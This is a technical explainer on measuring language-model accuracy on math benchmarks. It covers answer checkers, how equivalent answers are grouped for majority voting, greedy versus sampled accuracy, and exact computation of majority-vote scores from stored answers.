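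A language model can do the grading instead if it is given the problem, the answer key and the candidate answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are matrices, piecewise functions and other complex expressions. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed but two human annotators agreed with each other. o3 was right in 94% of them. This overstates the general difference in accuracy, because the sample leaves out every case on which the two graders agreed. But Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70, so its high precision on ordinary answers may not extend to complicated ones.

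When model graders err, they tend to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one with a false-positive rate of 33.6% on MATH-500, and others that approved a response consisting only of a colon. More recent graders can do much better. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, judged 113 of 114 constructed MATH-500 cases correctly. Its one mistake was accepting an empty answer, which a simple program could have filtered out beforehand.

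Many testers run the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a model. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about 3% more of the correct answers while keeping precision above 98%. The second stage matters more when answers take many forms. In *StudyBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problem solving, the rules alone recognized only 29.65% of the correct answers, counting as correct every answer that either the rules or the model grader accepted.

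### Why voting needs a second comparison

A program can compute averaged accuracy by comparing each answer with the key. For Maj@k, it must also compare the answers with one another to determine which are the same before it counts votes. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of 1/√3 and √3/3, which are equal but which a plain count would treat as different answers.

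Splitting the correct vote in this way can reverse the result. Suppose the key is 1/2 and a model answers seven times:

| Answer as written | Votes without merging | Votes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | merged with 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

Merging the two forms of the correct answer changes Maj@7 from 0 to 1, because 1/2 then beats the wrong answer, 2, by 4 votes to 3 instead of losing to it. Averaged accuracy is 4/7 either way, as long as the program accepts both forms when it compares them with the key. A tester can therefore grade every answer correctly and still compute the wrong majority-vote result. Failing to merge can also raise Maj@k, by splitting the votes for a wrong answer that has several forms.

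Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, found a split of this kind in stored MATH-500 outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They grouped the outputs by the expression that Math-Verify parsed from each. On one problem, four correct outputs gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and the two forms fell into separate groups, probably because the parser keeps decimals as decimals. Correct answers were split between groups on 123 of the 500 problems. Merging the correct groups on each problem raised the accuracy of a nine-vote majority only from 54.92% to 55.76%, so the splits rarely changed the winner.

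A full equivalence test on every pair of answers would match 11/2 with 5.5, but it can produce inconsistent groups. One checker in Xin's audit treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepts 10,001 for 10,000, and it would accept 10,002 for 10,001 but not for 10,000, so it is unclear whether the three answers belong in one group. With Math-Verify, the order of the two answers also matters, according to its documentation, because one of them is supposed to be the answer key.

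When Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model compare eight answers in pairs, its verdicts were sometimes inconsistent. They kept a match between two answers only if it was consistent enough with the verdicts on the other six, then grouped the answers that still matched. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) instead gives a model the whole list and asks for the most frequent answer, telling it to treat 0.75, 3/4 and 75% as the same. This takes one call rather than 28, but it leaves no record of individual comparisons to check.

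### Invalid answers in a vote

In a majority vote, the tester can exclude invalid answers from the vote, as Hariri and colleagues do, or count them all as votes for one wrong answer. Suppose that three of nine samples are correct, two agree on a wrong answer and four are invalid. If the tester excludes the invalid answers, the correct answer wins by 3 to 2. If the tester counts them, "no answer" wins with four votes. Averaged accuracy is 1/3 under both rules.

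Gui and colleagues measured how much such choices matter with nine votes per problem. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, and on GPQA Diamond, counting all invalid answers as votes for a single wrong answer changed accuracy by at most 0.30 points, because few outputs were invalid. The effect was much larger on the Adaptive-Consistency pools, which contain two older models' answers to reasoning questions, because 22.64% of those answers were invalid. The largest change was for Vicuna-13B on a set of two-option questions, where accuracy fell by 49.11 points, from 68.29% to 19.18%. Only 28.18% of that model's individual outputs were correct, which the 68.29% voting score does not show.

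A stricter extraction rule, which kept only the last boxed expression, left 36.50% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 outputs without a usable answer and cut voting accuracy from 54.92% to 37.36%. Missing boxes may not account for all of this loss, because the rule also compared boxes as text, without checking whether they were algebraically equivalent, and counted all the failed outputs as one answer, which could win the vote.

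The same rule barely affected a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, lowering its accuracy from 78.53% to 78.41%. Only 1.28% of that version's outputs lacked a usable box. Training therefore appears to add about 24 points with Math-Verify's extraction and about 41 with the last-box rule.

Abstention is closer to how people would use a vote, since someone who asks nine times can ignore a response with no answer. Testers still have to decide whether an abstention counts as one of the k samples. Gui and colleagues count it, so nine samples may yield only six votes. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, removed the invalid samples first and drew only from the rest. This choice hardly matters for Bahuguna's two models, which gave a readable answer to GPQA Diamond questions 99.5% and 98.6% of the time. But if a quarter of the outputs were invalid, removing them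 first would make the model look more reliable than it is, most obviously at k = 1.

### Checks on the stored outputs

The tester should compute the share of invalid answers separately for each model, as Bahuguna does. If 1% of one model's answers are invalid and 30% of another's are, the difference in their scores partly reflects formatting, or the effects of a template or token limit. Xin also recommends counting how often the checker crashed or timed out. One symbolic checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten keys, and recording a crash as a wrong answer lowers the model's score because of a fault in the checker.

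An extraction pattern can pick up the wrong text even when the invalid rate is low. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a page of developer documentation, recommends checking each extracted value against the set of allowed answers. That set would be the letters A to D for GPQA and the whole numbers from 0 to 999 for AIME.

A reviewer should then read a random sample of rejected outputs by hand. Even a small sample can reveal a serious fault. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems and the checker recognises 86% of its correct answers, with no wrong acceptances. Measured accuracy is then about 69%, and 36% of the rejected outputs are correct, or about 18 in a sample of 50. The share was similar in an audit cited in *Checking the Checkers*, where 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. If the grader is a model, the reviewer should also sample accepted outputs. Running a second checker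 and reading the cases where the two disagree finds errors faster, but misses errors that both make.

For voting, the program must group equivalent answers without using the key. Suppose the key is 1/2 and the five answers are 1/2, 0.5, 3/4, 0.75 and 75%. Proper grouping gives the wrong answer three votes and the correct one two. If the program instead grades every sample first and merges only those marked correct, the correct answer wins with two votes, because the three wrong ones stay separate with one vote each. The resulting score is too high because the program used the key to choose the winner, and a real user would not have the key.

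## Measuring single-answer accuracy: one greedy answer or an average

A tester can measure single-answer accuracy by grading one greedy answer to each problem, or by sampling several answers to each problem and averaging their scores. The two methods usually give similar scores for models that write short solutions. For reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, the scores can differ by more than 10 points, and the two methods can rank the models differently.

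### One path or all of them

Greedy decoding picks each token without regard to where it leads. Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is 5 and that the first token of the solution settles the outcome:

| First token | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 7 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 5 |

Greedy decoding takes A and answers 7, which is wrong, so greedy accuracy is 0. A sampled solution starts with B or C 60% of the time and reaches the correct answer, 5, so averaged accuracy is 0.6, apart from sampling noise. Because 5 is also the most common answer, a majority vote over enough samples will almost always select it. With 101 samples, the vote is correct about 98% of the time.

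If A led to the correct answer instead, and B and C to two different wrong ones, greedy accuracy would be 1 and averaged accuracy 0.4. Differences in the two directions partly cancel over a whole test, so greedy and averaged accuracy can be close over 500 problems even if they differ on many individual ones. Finding out how closely they agree for a given kind of model requires measuring both.

### Why testers sample reasoning models

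*DeepSeek-R1* describes a protocol that later work on reasoning models has often copied. Its developers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per output. They drew 64 responses to each problem on AIME and GPQA Diamond and 16 on MATH, so their pass@1 on AIME is an average over 64 responses (avg@64). They avoided greedy decoding because they found that it made long outputs more repetitive and made scores vary widely between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model.

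The best-known figures from this protocol are those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. In the report's first version, from January 2025, it scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 by averaged accuracy and 86.7% by a vote over 64 samples (cons@64). OpenAI's o1-0912 scored 74.4% and 83.3%, so the vote reversed the order of the two models. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports 77.9% for the average and the same 86.7% for the vote. By these later figures, R1-Zero leads o1-0912 on both scores. The gain from voting is 15.7 points in the first version and 8.8 in the *Nature* version, so citations of this example should specify the version.

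Later studies confirm the problem with repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all sometimes got stuck in loops. Within a family, the larger models looped less. Some reasoning models often looped even though ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same family rarely did.

Greedy decoding makes repetition loops hard to escape. If the most probable next token always continues the repetition, the model repeats itself until the output reaches the token limit. Sampling can pick a different token at any step and so leave the loop. If the chance of leaving were 1% per token, a sampled output would almost certainly do so within 500 tokens. Real loops can be harder to escape, because each repetition tends to make the next one more probable.

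Greedy decoding can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), between 50% and 61% of greedy outputs on two sets of competition problems ended in a loop. Greedy decoding had the lowest accuracy on both sets, at 30.6% and 42.1%. The best sampling method scored 9 to 16 points higher at every temperature tested.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a smaller effect in Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to 2 bits each. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of looping outputs from 28.8% to 18.0%. Compression damaged the 8-billion-parameter version so badly that it scored 16% to 17% at both settings.

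A looping output normally contains no final answer, so greedy accuracy on a reasoning model partly measures how often the model gets stuck. This weakness affects anyone who runs the model at temperature 0, but it is a poor guide to how the model performs at the settings its developers recommend.

Researchers still use both greedy decoding and sampling. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) used greedy decoding for its main results to make them reproducible, even though sampling improved both the new model and its baseline, mainly by reducing repetition.

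### Does pass@1 approximate greedy accuracy?

Some researchers treat the two scores as nearly interchangeable. In *AGPO*, a paper on a reinforcement-learning method, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) write that pass@1 computed from samples "approximates greedy decoding accuracy". Several studies have measured both scores on the same models, so the claim can be tested.

For small models without long reasoning, the accuracy of one greedy answer is fairly close to the average over sampled answers. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) compared one greedy run with six sampled runs for each of 12 combinations of model and test. Greedy accuracy was about equal to the sampled mean or slightly higher, by 2.8 points at most. In half of the combinations it beat the best of the six sampled runs, so the small advantage is probably real. A likely reason is that sampling sometimes picks a poor token where the best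 one was clear.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared greedy answers with single samples at a temperature of 0.7 on six combinations. Greedy answers scored higher in three and lower in three. Only one difference was statistically significant, a greedy lead of 5.7 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 11.0. Even with no true differences, six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time.

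*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against the claim. It evaluated two kinds of model, using both greedy decoding and an average over four samples. For Qwen2.5-Math, every greedy average was within 1.7 points of the four-sample average. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the two differed by 12 to 18 points because greedy decoding made the model repeat itself endlessly.

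| Models | Greedy minus sampled accuracy (points) | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Small models without long reasoning | up to +2.8 | *Hard or Just Unreached?* |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | −1.5 to +5.7 | *Sample More, Reflect Less* |
| Qwen2.5-Math | −1.7 to +1.7 | *Training-Free Prompt Selection* |
| Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits | −4.4 | *Extreme Low-Bit Inference* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −12 to −18 | *Training-Free Prompt Selection* |

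Greedy decoding also made the DeepSeek model's results less stable. Across training runs with different random seeds, the spread in accuracy was 0.4 to 1.0 points with sampling and 2.7 to 9.6 points with greedy decoding. A spread as large as the greedy one could easily hide a difference between two training methods.

The approximation is therefore reasonable for models that write short solutions but unreliable for reasoning models. Even where it works, it is an empirical result for the models tested, and the definitions of the two scores don't guarantee it.

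### Greedy and averaged rankings

If the greedy and average scores differed by the same number of points for every model, the gap would do little harm to a comparison. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two scores rank models in the same order. They ran 20 reasoning models on four contests of 30 problems each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025 (the Brown University Math Olympiad). Each model gave 80 sampled answers and one greedy answer to every problem.

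They compared the greedy and averaged rankings with Kendall's tau. To compute it, one takes every pair of models and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Hariri and colleagues used tau-b, a variant that adjusts for ties. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings order about 19 pairs, or 10%, differently.

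| Contest | Mean accuracy | Tau, greedy run against 80-sample average | Pairs in opposite orders, roughly | Tau, one sampled run against 80-sample average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.0% | 0.739 | 25 of 190 | about 0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 0.660 | 32 of 190 | about 0.79 |
| HMMT 2025 | 33.3% | 0.635 | 35 of 190 | 0.79 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 58.8% | 0.768 | 22 of 190 | about 0.81 |

The last column is needed because some disagreement is unavoidable. On a 30-problem contest, any ranking based on one answer per problem is noisy, whether the answers are greedy or sampled. Hariri and colleagues report that column's HMMT figure, and the other three are approximations derived from their results.

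On AIME 2024 and BrUMO 2025, the greedy run predicts the averaged ranking about as well as a typical sampled run does, so noise could explain most of the disagreement. On AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, it does worse by more than twice the standard deviation between sampled runs. On those two contests, sampling one answer per problem would have predicted the averaged ranking better than decoding one greedily.

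Hariri and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding explores too little on hard problems, where sampling can find another line of reasoning that works. Looping is another plausible cause, since some models are much more prone to it than others. Agreement was lowest on HMMT, the hardest of the four contests, though four contests are too few to establish a trend.

They also tried adding the greedy answer to a single sampled run as extra evidence about each model. This made the ranking steadier on all four contests, but on HMMT it also moved the ranking further from the one based on the 80-sample average. They recommend first checking on a small pilot sample that greedy and sampled rankings agree.

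### Why greedy runs still vary

Greedy decoding often gives different answers when the same question is run again, although repeatability is the usual argument for using it. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can change between runs.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which many testers run language models. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets about 0.0043, more than half of that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1.

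The order of the additions can change because a server processes many requests together in a batch, and its GPU programs split up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), who argue that these programs generally repeat their results exactly for a fixed batch. On this account, the output varies because the same request is processed in a different batch each time.

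*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a tiny numerical difference changes the greedy choice when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know". Every later token depends on that word, so the two solutions may reach different answers.

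Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the standard deviation of greedy accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, or nearly three of the 30 problems, and 1.04 points on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter solutions, it was 1.71 points on AIME. With FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, the variation on AIME disappeared for both models.

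Other software choices can also change greedy output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched between two attention backends, libraries that carry out the same step of the model's computation in different ways. The greedy output of Qwen3-8B changed on 55.1% of 256 GSM8K problems, compared with under 1% when Verma repeated runs with the same backend. Accuracy was 90.2% with one backend and 92.6% with the other. Verma does not conclude that the second is better, because one set of 256 problems cannot establish that.

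Repeated greedy runs can produce different text but often reach the same answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated greedy runs of four models on GSM8K questions and paraphrases of them, and only 1.2% to 2.3% of outcomes changed between right and wrong. About as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so overall accuracy hardly moved. A greedy score is therefore fairly repeatable on a large test of easy problems.

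Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran several reasoning strategies, such as tree search, 30 times each at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. The researchers name batching, other features of the provider's infrastructure and randomness within the strategies as possible causes, but did not test them.

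That result may not apply to plain greedy answers, because a strategy that calls the model many times gives small differences more chances to grow. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated ordinary runs of reasoning models, scores varied less at temperature 0 than at other temperatures, but they still varied. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's best and worst scores on AIME 2024 differed by more than 20 points across single sampled runs.

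A single sampled run is therefore no more trustworthy than a greedy one on a small test, but sampling lets the tester average many runs. For the reasoning model that varied by 9.15 points under greedy decoding, averaging 16 samples per problem reduced the standard deviation between set-ups to 1.72 points, and averaging 64 reduced it to 0.37. *Light-R1* (2025) found that averages over 16 or fewer responses could shift by more than 3 points between runs of the same model, and settled on 64.

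### What temperature does to averaged accuracy

Averaged accuracy avoids the dependence on a single path, but it depends on the temperature. In the example with first tokens A, B and C, temperature changes the score as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of A (wrong) | Averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
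| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Averaged accuracy approaches greedy accuracy as the temperature falls. In this example, raising the temperature helps because the most probable path, A, leads to a wrong answer. If A led to the correct answer and B and C to wrong ones, raising the temperature would lower the score. A test contains problems of both kinds, so a moderate change in temperature may have little net effect.

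Accuracy usually falls at high temperatures because the model samples improbable tokens often enough to disrupt its reasoning. The loss is largest for long solutions. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the solution, then 99.5% of 500-token solutions and 82% of 20,000-token solutions avoid such an error. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 1 in 10,000, the shares fall to 95% and 14%. Real models can correct some of their errors, so the actual loss should be smaller.

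In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem*, Qwen3.8-27B lost 10 to 18 points on mathematics tests at a temperature of 1.3 with a top-p of 0.95. It lost about one point at most with top-nσ sampling, which keeps only the tokens whose raw scores are close to the highest. *p-less Sampling* (2025) found that a distilled reasoning model also lost accuracy at higher temperatures with most sampling methods. Testers therefore need to report both the temperature and the rule for cutting off improbable tokens.

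Temperature can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. Training often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. If both versions are sampled at a temperature of 0.8, the trained one may score higher partly because its samples are less random. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that greedy accuracy avoids this problem, because changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely.

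### When to use greedy accuracy

Greedy accuracy is a useful second score in training experiments because greedy decoding involves no random sampling. If training raises averaged accuracy but not greedy accuracy, the gain may come from the model's sampling becoming less random rather than from better reasoning. This check works best on models that rarely loop, because less looping can by itself raise greedy accuracy.

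Greedy accuracy is also the right score for a product that will run at temperature 0, because it measures what users will get, including any repetitive loops. It is the only fair comparison with older results that came from greedy decoding, such as Minerva's single-answer scores. For a model that writes short solutions, one greedy run on a large test takes little compute and usually estimates averaged accuracy well enough.

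Yuan and colleagues recommend computing in FP32 when relying on a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, but they also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits, computes in 32 bits and uses 34% less memory than full FP32. If there is enough computing power, they prefer sampling several times and reporting the mean with error bars. People who test a model through a commercial interface usually cannot choose the number format or batch size, but they can repeat the greedy run a few times and report how much the scores differ.

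## Computing majority-vote accuracy from stored answers

The simplest way to measure Maj@k is to draw k responses to each problem, extract their answers, group the equivalent ones, and grade the answer with the most votes. Another batch of k responses might produce a different winner, so a tester can instead store a larger pool of n answers to each problem, grade the winner for every possible batch of k answers from the pool, and average the results. The pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues also averages over every possible batch.

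### The estimator

For each problem, the tester takes four steps:

1. Sample n answers under fixed settings, with n at least as large as k, and store them all.
2. Count how often each distinct answer occurs.
3. Take a vote in each subset of k answers. The subset scores 1 if the correct answer has more votes than any other, 1/t if it is one of t answers tied for first place, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the scores of all the subsets.

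If h(S) is the score of subset S, the result for one problem is

Maj@k = (1 / C(n, k)) × Σ h(S)

where the sum runs over all C(n, k) subsets of size k. The score on a test is the mean over its problems. One pool gives Maj@k for every k up to n, so the tester doesn't need new samples for each k.

Gui and colleagues use this estimator. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) defines the same one for a different task, matching names in a text to entries in a database. The researchers sampled ten answers per name, which gives at most 252 subsets for any k, so a computer can list them all.

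### A pool of five answers

The pool from the first section, 7, 7, 5, 5 and 3, is small enough to work through by hand. The correct answer is 7. For k = 3 there are ten subsets:

| Answers in the subset | Number of subsets | Vote | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 and any other answer | 3 | 7 wins | 1 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 4 | three-way tie | 1/3 |
| 7, 5, 5 | 2 | 5 wins | 0 |
| 5, 5, 3 | 1 | 5 wins | 0 |

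The scores add up to 3 + 4/3 = 13/3, and dividing by ten gives Maj@3 = 13/30, or about 0.433.

Only the first three subsets contain more than one correct answer, so the strict-majority score is 0.3. This is lower than the pool's averaged accuracy of 0.4, while the real vote does slightly better than a single answer. The pool's Pass@3 is 0.9.

### Ties

Four of the ten subsets end in a tie, so the tie rule has a large effect on this pool's score. Counting every tie as correct would raise the score to 0.7, and counting every tie as wrong would lower it to 0.3. A program that picks the smallest of the tied numbers would choose 3 each time and score 0.3, while one that picks the largest would choose 7 and score 0.7.

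Scoring a tie as 1/t avoids this arbitrariness. This is the average score from choosing one of the tied answers at random, without the noise of an actual random choice. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) uses the same rule for votes over eight presentations of a question, on the grounds that it does not favour the correct answer.

Many programs choose the tied answer that appeared first. If the samples are independent, each tied answer is equally likely to have come first, so this rule gives the same accuracy on average as a random choice. Haffoudhi and colleagues can therefore break ties by sample order in their working system and still use 1/t when they score it. But the order must not favor any answer. If a program applied the first-appearance rule to subsets of the five-answer pool in the order written above, 7 would win every tie. A similar bias could occur on a real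 test if the log lists short outputs first and short outputs are more often correct.

Breaking ties by a fixed preference, such as the lowest option label, is riskier because the correct answers may not be spread evenly over the labels. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) broke ties this way and then repeated the analysis with random tie-breaking. The ratio it studied, which concerns agreement on wrong answers, changed by at most 0.009. The tie-breaking rule made little difference there, but ties are more common when k is small or the answers are widely scattered.

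When k = 2 and ties are broken at random, voting has no systematic advantage over a single answer, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) points out. The two votes either agree or tie, and a tie between a correct and a wrong answer scores 1/2. For the five-answer pool, Maj@2 is exactly 0.4, the same as averaged accuracy. Checking that the two values match is a useful test of a scoring program, provided that all the answers are valid.

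### Why the average is unbiased, and why one batch is noisier

Averaging over subsets reuses each stored answer many times but still gives an unbiased estimate of the model's Maj@k on fresh samples. If k positions in the pool are fixed before sampling, such as the first, second and fifth, the answers in them are independent draws from the model's answer distribution, so their expected score is the true Maj@k. This holds for every choice of positions, so the average over subsets has the same expected value. Overlap between subsets affects only how much the average varies.

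In the toy case, the model gives 7 with probability 0.45, 5 with probability 0.40 and 3 with probability 0.15. In three fresh answers, 7 gets at least two votes with probability 0.425, and all three answers differ with probability 0.162. The true Maj@3 is therefore 0.425 + 0.162/3 = 0.479. The estimate of 0.433 from the five-answer pool is a little low because of chance in which five answers were sampled.

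A vote on one batch has the same expected value as the average over all subsets, but it varies more. Gui and colleagues prove this by splitting the variance of a single random subset's score into two parts, one from which answers are in the pool and the other from which subset votes. Averaging over all subsets removes the second part. In the five-answer pool, a single subset would have scored 1, 1/3 or 0, while the average is 0.433.

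The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a test of 30 problems that are all like the toy case, with a true Maj@3 of 47.9%:

| Method | Answers per problem | Standard deviation of the test score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on one batch of 3 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Five votes on separate batches of 3 | 15 | 3.8 |
| All 455 subsets of 15 answers | 15 | 3.3 |
| All 34,220 subsets of 60 answers | 60 | 1.7 |

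Most of the improvement comes from collecting more answers. Using every subset rather than five separate batches helps a little more and requires no extra sampling. But the 34,220 subsets are far less informative than 34,220 independent votes, because they all draw on the same 60 answers.

If n equals k, there is only one subset, and the estimator reduces to a single vote. Evaluation software often works this way. In an example from *Evaluation*, another page of NVIDIA's developer documentation, Llama 3.1 8B answers each GSM8K problem four times. The program reports 80.44% for the average accuracy of the four answers, 88.40% for majority@4 and 93.63% for pass@4. Much of the noise in the single votes cancels out over GSM8K's 1,319 problems, but much less would over AIME's 30, so it makes sense to store more answers there than the vote uses.

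The proof assumes that the answers are independent and that the prompt and sampling settings stay the same. Gui and colleagues could not check independence from the logs because none of the collections they analysed records its random seeds. If the answers are not independent, the average still describes the stored answers exactly, but it may not predict the result for new ones.

### Why correctness labels are not enough

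Many logs record only whether each answer was right or wrong. These logs are enough to compute averaged accuracy, Pass@k and the strict-majority score, which depend only on the number of correct answers. They are not enough to compute Maj@k, which also depends on how often the wrong answers agree with one another (error concentration).

Gui and colleagues show how much agreement among wrong answers can affect majority-vote accuracy, using a pool of 20 valid answers, 8 of them correct, and nine votes. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, Maj@9 is 20.5%. If they are all different, it is 97.8%. Both cases have the same correctness labels and an averaged accuracy of 40%.

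These figures are the lowest and highest values that such a pool allows. Let R be the number of correct answers in a random subset of k. If c of the n stored answers are correct, the probability that R equals r is

P(R = r) = C(c, r) × C(n − c, k − r) / C(n, k)

and the bounds are

lower bound = P(R > k/2) + 1/2 × P(R = k/2)

upper bound = P(R ≥ 2) + 1/k × P(R = 1)

The lower bound applies when all the wrong answers agree. The correct answer then needs more than half of the votes to win, and it scores 1/2 if it gets exactly half. The upper bound applies when all the wrong answers differ. Each wrong answer then has one vote, so two correct votes are enough to win, and a single correct vote ties with every other answer in the subset.

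Every other pattern of wrong answers gives an accuracy within this range, because merging two wrong answers into one can only produce a stronger rival to the correct answer, and splitting one into two can only produce weaker rivals. This holds when all correct answers form one group and every answer is valid. For the five-answer pool at k = 3, the actual accuracy is 0.433, between the bounds of 0.3 and 0.5.

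Knowing the number of answer options narrows the range, because the wrong answers can't all differ if there are only a few options. Suppose the pool of 20 came from a question with four options. In the best case, the 12 wrong answers would split evenly into three groups of four, which lowers the upper bound from 97.8% to 70.3%. The lower bound stays at 20.5%, since all 12 wrong answers could still be the same.

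With only two options, all the wrong answers are the same, so the bounds are equal. If k is also odd and all the answers are valid, Maj@k equals the strict-majority score.

Gui and colleagues calculated these ranges for four model configurations on 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, again with nine votes:

| What the log records | Width of the range, across the four configurations (points) |
|---|---|
| Correctness labels | 16.28 to 33.48 |
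| Labels and the number of invalid answers | 11.44 to 21.47 |
| Labels, invalid answers and the number of options | 7.80 to 14.04 |
| The count of every answer | 0 |

The number of invalid answers matters because they aren't counted in the vote. If the log doesn't record that number, every answer marked wrong might have been invalid, and the upper bound on Maj@k rises to Pass@k.

Even the third row is too imprecise for many comparisons. The exact scores for gpt-oss-20b were 45.49% at medium reasoning effort and 47.66% at high effort, a difference of about 2 points, which is far smaller than the uncertainty left in either score. Testers can avoid this imprecision by saving the count of each distinct answer, which takes only a few numbers per problem.

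### Counting without listing the subsets

Listing every subset soon becomes impractical, since a pool of 64 answers has about 27.5 billion subsets of nine. The usual shortcut is to draw a few thousand subsets at random, take a vote in each and average the results.

Gui and colleagues offer an exact alternative that works with the answer counts. It relies on the fact that many subsets contain the same number of each answer and so have the same result. The program goes through these steps for one problem:

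1. Choose r, the number of correct answers in the subset. The other k − r places go to wrong answers.
2. Go through the distinct wrong answers one at a time. For each, consider taking 0, 1, 2 or more copies, but never more than r, because a wrong answer with more than r votes would beat the correct one.
3. Keep a running table of the number of ways to have chosen s wrong answers so far, with exactly t of the distinct answers at r votes. Those t answers tie with the correct one.
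4. After the last wrong answer, take the entries with s = k − r. Divide each by t + 1, since the correct answer shares first place with t others, and add them up.
5. Multiply by C(c, r), the number of ways to choose the correct answers.
6. Repeat for every r from 1 up to the smaller of c and k, add the results and divide by C(n, k).

In step 3, if a wrong answer occurs m times in the pool, there are C(m, l) ways to take l copies of it. The program multiplies each existing entry by this number and adds the product to the entry for s + l, raising t by one if l equals r. This technique, called dynamic programming, saves work because each entry counts many subsets that the program never has to list.

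For the five-answer pool at k = 3, the wrong answers are two 5s and one 3:

| Correct answers (r) | Ways to choose them | Permitted wrong answers | Wrong answers tied with 7 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | one 5 and the 3: 2 ways | 2 | 2 × 2 / 3 = 4/3 |
| 2 | 1 | one 5 or the 3: 3 ways | 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The total is 13/3, and dividing by the ten subsets gives 13/30 again.

Gui and colleagues compared this method with random subsets on five pools of 64 answers per question, using 9, 17 and 33 votes. Depending on the pool, the root mean squared error was between 0.19 and 0.64 percentage points with 2,000 random subsets and between 0.06 and 0.28 with 10,000. Exact counting was faster than 2,000 random subsets in 14 of the 15 settings and faster than 10,000 in all of them.

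The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with 33 votes. That pool had a median of 22 distinct answers per question, compared with at most 5.5 in the others, and the table grows with the number of distinct answers.

Errors this small would mostly average out over a test of several hundred problems, so a published score based on 10,000 random subsets is usable. Exact counting is faster, and two people with the same counts get the same number. Neither method removes the uncertainty from having only 64 answers. Drawing more subsets brings the estimate closer to the exact average for the pool, but that average may differ from the true Maj@k.

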